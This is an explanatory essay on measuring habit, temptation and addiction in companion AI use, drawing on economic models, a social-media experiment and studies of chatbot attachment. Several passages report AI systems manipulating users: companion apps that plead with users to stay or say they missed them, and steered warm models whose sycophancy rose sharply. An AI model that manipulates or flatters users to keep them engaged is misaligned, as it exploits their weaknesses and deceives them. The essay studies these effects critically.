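x = (ζ·s + ξ − p + γ) / (−η) = 0.4·s + 0.9

In the first month, she has no stock and talks for 0.9 hours a day. Half of that carries over, so she begins the second month with a stock of 0.45. This adds 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.18 hours, and her use rises to 1.08 hours a day. The increases shrink each month, and her use settles when the stock stops changing. With ρ at 0.5, that happens when her stock, s, equals her daily use, x. Then x = 0.4·x + 0.9, so x is 1.5 hours.

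Without temptation, the 0.9 in the equation would be 0.6, and her use would settle at 1 hour.

| Month | Hours a day with temptation | Hours a day without temptation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Settled | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Temptation adds 0.3 hours a day at once and 0.5 in the long run. The effect grows, although γ stays at 0.3, because the extra talk each evening builds up the stock. A bigger stock makes talking on later evenings more attractive, even apart from temptation. A trial that removed temptation for only a few weeks would therefore underestimate how much of Petra's settled use is due to temptation.

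Her use settles only because the habit is fairly weak. If ζ were 1 or more and the other numbers stayed the same, each month's increase would be at least as large as the one before, and her use would climb until something outside the model, such as her job, stopped it.

Naivete doesn't change these figures. If Petra has full projection bias, she doesn't act on her forecasts, so she talks for just as long whether or not she foresees her lapses. Naivete does affect whether she would accept a time limit.

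### Is she better off at ninety minutes?

We can score the result by Petra's utility as she judges it in advance, leaving out immediate temptation, though this is only one way to do it. Economists dispute whether her advance judgment should take priority over her judgment in the moment, but Gruber and Köszegi used this standard for their tax.

If φ is zero, her utility is 0.675 at 1.5 hours and 0.5 at 1 hour. She is better off with temptation because her two mistakes partly offset each other. Each evening's talk makes later talks more valuable, but because of her projection bias she doesn't count this as a reason to talk. If she followed her own plans, she would talk too little, and temptation makes her talk more. With these numbers, her settled utility would be highest at 3 hours a day.

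The tempted Petra is slightly worse off in the first month, level in the second, and ahead from the third onwards, so the gain doesn't depend on looking only at the end point either.

Now let φ be −0.5, so that each unit of stock costs her 50 pence a day in tiredness and neglected friendships. Her utility is −0.075 at 1.5 hours and 0 at 1 hour, so temptation now makes her worse off, and she would have done better never to start. The ranking of the two utilities reverses at φ = −0.35.

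Petra talks for the same number of hours in both cases, because φ doesn't appear in the equation for x. Talking less on a given evening can't undo the good or harm from her past use. It would only reduce the stock she carries into later months, and she overlooks that effect.

We can't even tell temptation from ordinary taste by minutes of use alone. A third Petra, with no temptation but a ξ − p of 0.9, would also start at 0.9 hours and settle at 1.5.

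| | ξ − p | γ | φ | Utility at 1.5 hours | Utility where she would settle without temptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong taste | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 (1.5 hours) |
| Temptation, harmless stock | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.5 (1 hour) |
| Temptation, harmful stock | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.075 | 0 (1 hour) |

The company's record of minutes would be identical for all three.

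The same problem arises when a company improves its product. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), distinguishes engaging features from addictive ones, which users would reject if they chose in advance. Suppose the company makes its conversations better and raises ξ by 0.1. The Petra with a harmful stock now talks for 100 minutes a day, and her utility rises from −0.075 to about 0.06. If the company instead raises γ by 0.1, perhaps with a well-timed notification, she also talks for 100 minutes, but her utility falls to about −0.11.

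### How far the example reaches

The example shows that a complete record of use can be consistent with either benefit or harm. Raising the price for a month wouldn't distinguish them, since φ doesn't affect how use responds to the price either. The example isn't evidence that benefit and harm are equally likely, or that companion AI does any harm. Its numbers are invented, and a real φ might be strongly positive for one user and strongly negative for another.

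Full projection bias is also an extreme assumption. The smokers Gruber and Köszegi studied cut down before a tax took effect, so they must have given some thought to their later habit. The social media users Allcott and colleagues studied came much closer to full projection bias. If Petra looks ahead even a little, φ influences her choices, because she talks less when she expects the stock to hurt her.

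But this doesn't let us infer φ from her minutes of use. In an online appendix on partial foresight, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song show that φ and ξ affect use only through a single combined number. A user who greatly enjoys the talks but expects them to harm her later can behave exactly like one who enjoys them less and expects no harm. For this reason, Allcott and colleagues say that they can't offer a full analysis of welfare. They note that after a longer time with less social media, people might find more peace of mind or might regret losing touch with friends and family.

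None of this would matter much if Petra were rational, because she would know φ and allow for it. The missing value of φ becomes a problem only when users misjudge their future or can't act on what they know. Finding φ requires a different kind of evidence, such as how people feel and live after several months of using a companion less.

Even Petra's willingness to pay for a time limit would not settle the matter. Suppose she is fully sophisticated and can buy a limit that removes temptation completely. On any given evening, with her stock as it stands, the limit saves her 0.3 hours she would rather spend on something else. She values that time at an average of 15 pence an hour, so she would pay 4.5 pence a day. She would pay the same whether φ is 0 or −0.5, because projection bias makes her overlook the effect on her stock when she buys the limit, just as it does when she talks. Yet in the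 long run, the limit would leave her 7.5 pence a day better off if her stock is harmful and 17.5 pence a day worse off if it is harmless.

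## How can habit and lack of self-control be measured in a digital product?

Petra's minutes of use cannot show whether she is tempted or enjoys the talks. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless tried to measure addiction from usage records in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*. They fitted a habit model to the viewing records of about 11,000 people on short-video apps. They treated the time a person had already watched in a session as the habit stock, and found that a bigger stock went with a stronger apparent liking for the next video. But someone with a free evening will watch more both early and late in a session, with or without a habit. Their measure of liking also included the share of each video watched, so watch time helped measure both habit and liking. And because the stock restarted after any break of more than an hour,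 the method cannot detect a habit that builds up over months.

To find out whether past use of a product causes later use, researchers have to change how much randomly chosen people use it. Allcott and colleagues did this for social media in 2020.

### A payment and a time limit

The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. The analysis covers 1,933 people. Only about 6% dropped out after learning which group they were in.

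The researchers offered to pay a random quarter of participants to use the six apps less. Over three weeks, these participants would earn $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, or $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. The researchers announced the offer three weeks before it began and kept recording use for six weeks after it ended.

In a separate draw, 60% of participants got access to time limits. They could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some users could extend the limit at once, some had to wait between two and twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, though the survey guided people through the process.

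Each comparison in the experiment measures a different part of the model from the previous section.

| Comparison | What it identifies | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid and unpaid groups, before payments began | Projection bias (α) | 0.90 |
| Paid and unpaid groups, during payments | Response to price (η) | −2.68 |
| Paid and unpaid groups, after payments ended | Strength of the habit (ζ) and survival of the stock (ρ) | 3.08 and 0.30 |
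| Groups with and without limits | Temptation (γ) | $1.09 an hour |
| Forecast and actual use, with neither treatment | Temptation that people fail to foresee (γ − γ̃) | $0.27 an hour |

### What the payment showed

While the payments lasted, the paid group spent 56 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the unpaid group, a 39% reduction. So people valued much of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour.

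In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other group. Over the next three weeks, the gap was 12 minutes. Neither group was being paid by then, so the remaining gap is evidence of habit. Weaker cravings may not be the reason, though. Allcott and colleagues note that people may also have let online friendships lapse or forgotten some of what they had learned about using the apps.

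Someone who foresees a habit and acts on it should start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit makes it easier to use the apps less during the paid weeks. The paid group used the apps for 5 minutes a day less in the weeks beforehand, but most of that reduction came just after the announcement, whereas a forward-looking person would have cut back most as the payments approached. In the second half of that period the gap was 2 minutes a day, about 12% of the model's prediction for people with no projection bias. Yet participants forecast the payment's effects well, expecting it to cut their use by 52 minutes a day and correctly expecting some of the reduction to last. They knew about the habit but hardly allowed for it when deciding how much to use the apps.

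### What the limits showed

Access to limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About 89% of the people offered limits set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. The limits they chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but people often extended them. They spent roughly half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone.

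The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the limits for three more weeks and taking various sums of money, knowing that a few of them would get what they chose. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. 42% of participants gave up nothing, as a consistent planner would, but 20% gave up more than $10.

Demand for a restriction does not always indicate a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym, and found that take-up partly reflected mistaken beliefs and haphazard judgments of what the contracts were worth. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for weeks, and that those who wanted them most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is a fair answer for the group as a whole, although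 a single person's $4.20 could still be a careless choice. Yet only 5% of the sample had used any limiting app before the study, perhaps because people did not know about such apps or found them too easy to override.

People who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and offered money for accurate forecasts. The error is small, but the model implies that they underestimated their temptation by a quarter.

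### How 24 minutes becomes 31% of use

The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, slightly more than their average effect over twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they take these 24 minutes as the immediate effect of temptation. They use the payment experiment to convert this effect into dollars. Since $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, they estimate γ at about $1.09 an hour, the payment that would cut use by 24 minutes.

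Habit then enlarges the effect, as in Petra's example, because lower use shrinks the stock that drives later use. With the estimated values of ζ, η and ρ, each minute people permanently cut from their daily use eventually removes about half a minute more through the smaller stock. That half minute removes another quarter of a minute, and so on. The total reduction is nearly twice the original cut, or 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

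The experiment measured about half of the 31% directly, and the other half is an extrapolation. The model assumes that habits fade at a constant rate and that use changes linearly with price. It also predicts that the effect of the limits would grow over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but the effect fell slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. People may have lost the motivation to keep their limits tight, or habits may respond differently to limits than to prices. However, the model assumes that limits remove all temptation, which makes 31% a conservative estimate because people kept extending their limits. Most of the alternative calculations gave a higher figure.

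### Overuse of something valuable

Individuals differ widely from the average. In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They inferred this spread from how tight a limit each person set, so the estimates will miss people who have a problem but don't recognise it.

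The estimated loss from overuse is about $4.62 per person over three weeks. The shortfall in value rises from almost nothing for the least wasteful of the 24 extra minutes a day to $1.09 an hour for the most wasteful. The average shortfall is half the maximum, which comes to about 22 cents a day. The estimate is close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep their limits, but it leaves out φ, the lasting effect of past use on well-being, which the experiment could not measure.

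The loss comes to about $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. The brief compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. People can use a product more than they want to and still be much better off with it. Petra might wish she talked to her companion for an hour instead of ninety minutes, and still lose a great deal if the company shut it down.

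The figures come from a particular group at an unusual time. The experiment began in the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual. Participants were 34 years old on average, and they were more educated and more likely to be women than American adults overall. Adjusting for such differences raises the estimated effect of self-control problems. The study included nobody under 18 and took place before short videos spread across most platforms. Offering limits without guiding people through the settings would probably have had a smaller effect.

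### Has anyone tried this with companion AI?

A brief search in December 2026 found no version of this experiment for companion AI. The closest is the ChatGPT trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, as a habit model would predict. But there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT logs that some participants shared. The trial also had no time limits, so it could not measure temptation.

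Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and four weeks after the study they asked participants whether they had carried on. This comparison is a weak guide to users like Petra, because the researchers paid people to talk to Replika, whereas she chose her companion. Even if most participants stopped, a minority could have formed a strong habit.

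A larger four-week trial randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not separate the effects of AI from those of the season. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that assigned topics may have reduced emotional use. The researchers would also like to test memory and other personal settings.

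### A trial for companion AI

A better trial would recruit adults who have talked to a companion most days for at least three months. After three weeks of ordinary use, the researchers would make three independent random draws.

| Treatment | What participants get | What it would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Money for talking less over three weeks, announced three weeks ahead | Response to price, habit and foresight |
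| Limits | Daily limits that they set themselves, available for six months | Temptation and demand for limits |
| Quiet companion | No notifications, and no pleas to stay or remarks about having missed the user | How much the product's own messages add to habit and temptation |

The last treatment has no counterpart in the social media experiment. Companion apps can message a user who is trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) compared farewell messages from real apps with a plain "Goodbye and take care." If limits reduce use by much less among people with a quiet companion, some of the temptation came from the messages.

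The trial would need to be large. With 1,933 people, the margin of error on the final 12-minute effect was about 6 minutes either way. With 500 people whose use varied as much, it would be about 11 minutes, barely small enough to distinguish the effect from zero.

A study of a companion AI should record how many days people use it as well as for how long. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people who felt dependent on chatbots differed from others in how often they used them and how their use had changed, but not in the length of their sessions. Every three weeks, participants would forecast their use and say how much money they would give up to keep their limits. Each morning, they would answer a short message about whether they had talked for longer than they meant to. Surveys would cover sleep, loneliness, time with other people and how much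 participants enjoy the talks. The surveys could also cover signs of addiction that users have described, such as being unable to stop thinking about the chatbot, which UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports from an analysis of 334 Reddit posts.

Estimating φ takes longer. Three weeks of payment changes the habit stock too briefly to show how a smaller stock affects someone's life, so the limits should last six months, with a survey after a year. Keeping people in the trial for that long would be hard. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) recontacted 1,182 Character.AI users after about a year, but only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If people who quit are less likely to answer, the responses will make the habit look stronger than it is. Paying participants mainly at the end, as Allcott and colleagues did, would help keep them in the trial.

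### What does not carry over

Social media feeds also learn from their users, but memory of the user is a larger part of what a companion offers. If Petra talks less for three weeks, her companion will have less recent information about her, and she may find it less worth talking to afterwards. The researchers would attribute this to a fading habit, although part of the change is in the product. Her companion could also greet her so warmly after her absence that her use recovers faster than her habit alone would explain. The trial should therefore log what the companion stores and how it greets returning users. Researchers can also vary memory directly, as *Tailored to you* (2026) did in an experiment that measured closeness and over-reliance, but they should do this with new users, who have no shared history to lose.

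Payments may also work differently for companions. Few people feel disloyal to Instagram when they accept $2.50 to close it, but *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which Replika users felt that the companion had needs they had to attend to. If Petra refuses to be paid to neglect her companion, the model will overestimate temptation. If the payment cut use by 14 minutes instead of 56, while limits still cut it by 24, the estimate of temptation would quadruple to more than $4 an hour, only because people responded less to the payment. The researchers should report the effect of limits in minutes and treat any dollar figure with suspicion.

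Petra could also switch more easily to another chatbot after reaching her limit on one app, so the limit has to cover all of them. But a limit on ChatGPT might block her work unless she keeps her personal conversations in a separate account.

People use social media partly because their friends do, so one person's overuse can increase other people's. This complication mostly doesn't apply to companion AI, because Petra's companion is no less useful to her if her friends give theirs up.

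### Ethical limits

In 2023, Replika's developer changed without warning how its companions behaved. *Alignment Is Not Enough* recounts that users reported grief like that felt when a human relationship ends, and some reported suicidal thoughts. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also cites evidence of withdrawal-like symptoms after companion services shut down. These reports don't show how common such reactions are, but they are serious enough to rule out some designs.

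No group should have to give up a companion completely, and the researchers should never delete its memory or secretly alter its personality. People in the quiet-companion group should know in advance what will change. The software should warn participants before a limit closes a conversation and lift the limit at once in a crisis, even though this makes the limit a weaker measure of temptation. Participants should be able to leave at any time and keep what they have earned, and a clinician should be on call. The payments should be small enough that somebody short of money doesn't feel forced to give up their main source of comfort. To protect privacy, software on the participant's device could count minutes and classify messages without sending the conversations to the researchers.

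The trial could also offer every group the same help with building human connections, so that this support would not distort the comparison between groups. In the users' accounts collected in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, deleting the app worked for some people and failed for others. All four people with a companion-type attachment who tried to build human connections said that it helped.

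These protections would make the sample less representative. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a companion trial would also lose many of the people who would find it hardest to cut back. Its estimates would apply to people like Petra, who can imagine an evening without the companion, and might badly understate the habit of someone who can't.

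## Do people go on wanting an AI companion after they like it less?

Payments and time limits show how strongly a product draws people, but not how much they enjoy it. Petra might talk for ninety minutes a night in December because the talks have got better, or because she craves them even though she now finds them rather dull. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the drive to seek it *wanting*. The two usually rise and fall together, but since 1993 the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that they depend on partly separate brain processes. In their account of drug addiction, repeated use makes the wanting process more sensitive. The sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner then triggers a stronger urge, even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before, and often less.

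### How wanting fits the models of habit

Someone can want a companion more while liking it less and still be choosing well. If Petra's habit is harmful in the sense of Becker and Murphy's model, she enjoys her evenings with the companion less than she used to, but her evenings without it have worsened even more. She therefore wants to talk to it more than before, and each night she would be right to do so.

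Berridge and Robinson describe an urge that can exceed anything the person gains by giving in to it. This urge is closer to temptation, which is γ in Allcott and colleagues' model. But γ stays the same however much Petra has used the companion, while in Berridge and Robinson's account the urge would grow with her habit stock.

The difference greatly affects Petra's welfare. In the earlier worked example, a bigger stock made each hour more valuable to her (ζ was 0.4), and she settled at ninety minutes a day with a utility of 0.675. Suppose instead that the stock adds nothing to the value of an hour, but each unit of it adds 0.4 to her temptation. Her use follows the same equation and settles at the same ninety minutes, but her utility there is −0.225. Without any temptation, she would talk for 36 minutes a day and have a utility of 0.18. Because her use is the same in both cases, somebody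 has to ask her repeatedly over the months how much she enjoys the talks to tell which case applies.

### A trial with a dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied *relationship-seeking* over four weeks. This is behaviour by which an AI invites a personal bond, such as using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, telling the user more about "itself" over time and appearing invested in the user.

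The researchers adjusted the chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal workings. The usual method is to give a chatbot written instructions, but a user can override those in conversation. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before producing the next word. The researchers used thousands of example conversations, each with a warm reply and a distant one, to train another list of numbers, called a *steering vector*. Adding this vector to the activations partway through the model makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta has released for anyone to run.

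A multiplier, λ, sets the model's warmth, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). At 0, the model behaves as Meta built it. When simulated users asked strongly steered models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, the models' scores moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with a drop of about four points for models with written instructions.

The dial changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore compared a warm, agreeable AI with a cold, less agreeable one, and we can't tell from it which quality people responded to.

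The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults for the main trial, matching the census for age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them began the conversations. The researchers paid them to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They separately randomized which version of the AI each person used (one of five values of λ), whether the person discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About 90% finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered a survey about a month later.

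### What happened to liking and attachment

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking AI (λ above zero) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero). All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, too small to detect | No clear change |
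| Sadness that the week's talks were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in both groups |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Feeling fell in both groups |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end |

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones fell from 11 points to 4, and only about half of that fall came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. Over the month, the warm versions lost about 3 points out of 100, and people still found them more engaging than the cold ones at the end.

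Every Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this *separation distress* and use it as their main measure of wanting. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with a warmer AI. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. A steadily growing craving should have shown up in the second and third weeks too. People are often sad when an evening class ends without having craved it during the term. However, participants with a warm AI were sadder about the same ending than the others, so the AI's design did make a difference.

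Kirk and colleagues' participants came to mind losing the AI more, yet their sense of being understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with a warmer AI. The researchers point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships, while the bond deepens and brings benefits.

Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, so more warmth didn't always have more effect. The researchers compare this to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. With addictive drugs, by contrast, a bigger dose typically deepens dependence. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, and relationship-seeking was rising by roughly a point a year on a ten-point scale, so ordinary assistants were approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

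People clearly noticed the AI's memory, but memory did not detectably change how much they liked the AI and moved them only about 3 points towards seeing it as a friend. This is some evidence against the idea that a shared history is what keeps people like Petra coming back. But four weeks of short talks may be too little history to matter, and people thought the warm versions were more personalised even when those versions remembered nothing.

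### Was it the same people?

Average liking could fall and average sadness could rise because of changes in different people, so the researchers estimated both trends for each participant, across all versions of the AI.

| | Sadness at endings rose | Sadness at endings fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation, because these people grew sadder about stopping while liking the AI less. That is a strong label, since the classification depends only on the direction of each trend, and a tiny fall in liking with a tiny rise in sadness is enough to qualify.

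The table also contains evidence that wanting mostly followed liking. Sadness about endings rose for 68% of participants, and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of participants would have shown both, but 23% did. Sadness rose for 77% of those who came to like the AI more, compared with 56% of those who came to like it less.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative than the 23%. Kirk and colleagues express them as a *number needed to harm*, a medical measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more to be affected. It was 23 for a warm AI rather than a cold one, and also 23 for emotional conversations rather than political ones. For a warm AI and emotional conversations together, compared with a cold AI and political conversations, it was 11. Their odds ratios imply that about 27% of people in the warm, emotional group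 had the dependency profile, against about 18% in the cold, political group. Few of that 18% can have become hooked on a cold AI's company by discussing policy with it for a month, so the difference of nine percentage points is the better estimate of a companion-like AI's effect.

Four weeks with a warm AI rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), so better health doesn't appear to explain the attachment. Participants felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to the warm AI, but this lift faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 of a standard deviation) than those who discussed politics.

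### Sadness is not quite craving

A warm AI made people more interested in future companionship after a month of use but had no such effect after one session, which suggests that repetition matters. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single session, and people who sign up for twenty conversations may differ from people who sign up for one. The same doubt applies to a test at the end, in which the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them spend a little of their own time saying goodbye. In the month-long trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high in that trial as among people who had just had their only session.

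Participants also could not choose how long to talk. The trial recorded how they felt about stopping and what they intended to do later, but not whether they would have kept talking late into the night. Wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, can push people towards something they neither expect to enjoy nor think they want. A survey question about sadness would probably miss it.

The sadness might have been partly for the AI's sake. Participants with a warm AI moved 14 points towards regarding it as a friend rather than a tool, rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious, and were about 5 points more inclined to believe that it really is conscious. Someone who half believes that a chatbot has feelings has a reason to be sorry when it is shut down, even if they haven't formed a habit of using it.

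These effects are all small, and they come from people who were paid to talk for ten minutes at most. Petra talks for nine times as long, unpaid. The trial gives good evidence that a warmer design makes people more attached without making the AI more helpful or leaving them better off, but much weaker evidence that ordinary users come to crave something they no longer enjoy.

### People who say they are addicted

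Some users have a much harder time. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Karen Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types of addiction. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-play and invented worlds. In 86, they were emotionally attached to a chatbot as a companion, and in 13 they kept pursuing questions and information. The other entries had no clear type.

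The researchers checked these accounts for the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) applied the same checklist to 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. The most common complaint, in 60 posts, was frustration at being unable to stop. Forty teenagers put the app ahead of everything else, and 15 described quitting and going back. Some reported skipping classes or meals, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.

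These accounts clearly describe broken plans, but few describe fading pleasure. Shen and colleagues' list of reported symptoms does not include tolerance, in which the same amount of use satisfies less, and only five of the teenagers' posts mentioned needing more use to stay satisfied. One of Shen's users said the chats were the only thing that still excited them. Another had cried over the hours spent on something imaginary, but said it felt good.

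Some teenagers left when they stopped enjoying the app. In 17 posts, users said they had quit because new content filters made the bots dull, including one who had once spent more than ten hours a day on the app. Another 18 said they used it less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. These teenagers seem to have wanted the app less as they liked it less. Others wanted to stop but couldn't, and they seem more like the Petra who breaks her plan every night than like someone who craves a thing she no longer enjoys.

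Agarwal and Bogucka found that disruption to daily life was less common with AI romantic partners than with AI coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). Posts about partners often involved using the companion to manage moods (38%) or strong attachment (15%). The researchers extracted only 8,207 interactions from 248,830 posts, so the data are not a census of users.

### What a search for addiction finds

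None of these studies can show how common addiction is. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "craving", and Shen and colleagues dropped entries whose writers had not experienced the problem themselves. The 55% who described salience are therefore a share only of people who already thought they were addicted and had listed symptoms. The 318 posts came from 291 accounts over more than two years, on a Character.AI forum with more than 2.5 million members. Most users never post, whether they are unhappy or content.

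Researchers can also skew a sample when they choose which posts to keep after a search. Agarwal and Bogucka kept posts from the Character.AI forum only if they had a popularity score above 25, and posts about dramatic experiences may attract more votes than posts about ordinary use. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They then told the model to pick out quotations, giving priority to dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. This is a sensible way to learn what overreliance feels like, but it will find many examples in almost any collection of posts. They also found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

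The posts can't establish causes. Twenty-two of the role-play entries in Shen and colleagues' study mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it disrupts a person's life. Some of these people had the problem before they used the chatbot, which then made their daydreams more vivid. Many of the teenagers had turned to Character.AI because they were already lonely or distressed. Without a comparison group, we can't know how they would have fared with a games console instead.

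Still, the posts are good evidence that severe cases exist. A month-long trial with ten-minute sessions would be very unlikely to produce such cases, and a survey of the general population might include only a few.

### Do the studies amount to addiction?

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2026) reports on a critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared what researchers had measured in 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In classic attachment theory, people stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction requires losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite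 real harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either, and they describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead.

This conclusion is more about the evidence than about users, because a study that didn't check for loss of control could not have shown it. The review was not exhaustive, since the records of the original search had not survived. It also grouped modern chatbots with care robots and older scripted programs, though it sorted the studies by type.

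The definitions also help in judging the newer work. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and a wish to discuss problems with the AI, which cover roughly two of the four functions of attachment, but they did not measure loss of control. The Reddit posts describe loss of control, neglected priorities and harm, but no clinician examined the writers. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on AI dependence may confuse emotional with practical reliance. An accountant who can't work on a spreadsheet without ChatGPT could score as high as someone who can't sleep without a goodnight message from Replika.

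Other researchers think the stronger terms fit. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose applying a behavioural addiction framework to intensive chatbot use, mainly because of the effects they say it may have on vulnerable people. A summary from Harvard D3, a research institute on digital technology, describes companions as "hyper attachment objects" that offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Feeling close is only part of what attachment theory requires, but it suggests that the companion was more than a pastime for these users.

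*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 Replika users that linked signs of dependence to a better relationship with the companion. The researchers recruited these users from companion groups on social media, where keen users gather. We would still expect this link if people mostly wanted a companion because they liked it, but we would expect the opposite if dependence set in as enjoyment faded.

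The economic argument doesn't depend on how psychologists settle this. Petra loses sleep when she breaks her plans, whether or not anybody would diagnose her. The clinical threshold matters for deciding who needs treatment, but a company can profit from a weakness well below it.

### When the companion disappears

Companies sometimes close a companion service or change it overnight, which lets researchers see how attached its users were. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of dependency and loss, most often involving Replika. After shutdowns, memory wipes and new content filters, users described crying, insomnia, low mood and a sense that a stranger had replaced someone they knew, and some called it murder. Friends who found the relationship silly offered little comfort, so many users mourned together in online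 forums. The evidence comes largely from interviews and posts, and the reviewers stress that it is not based on clinical diagnoses.

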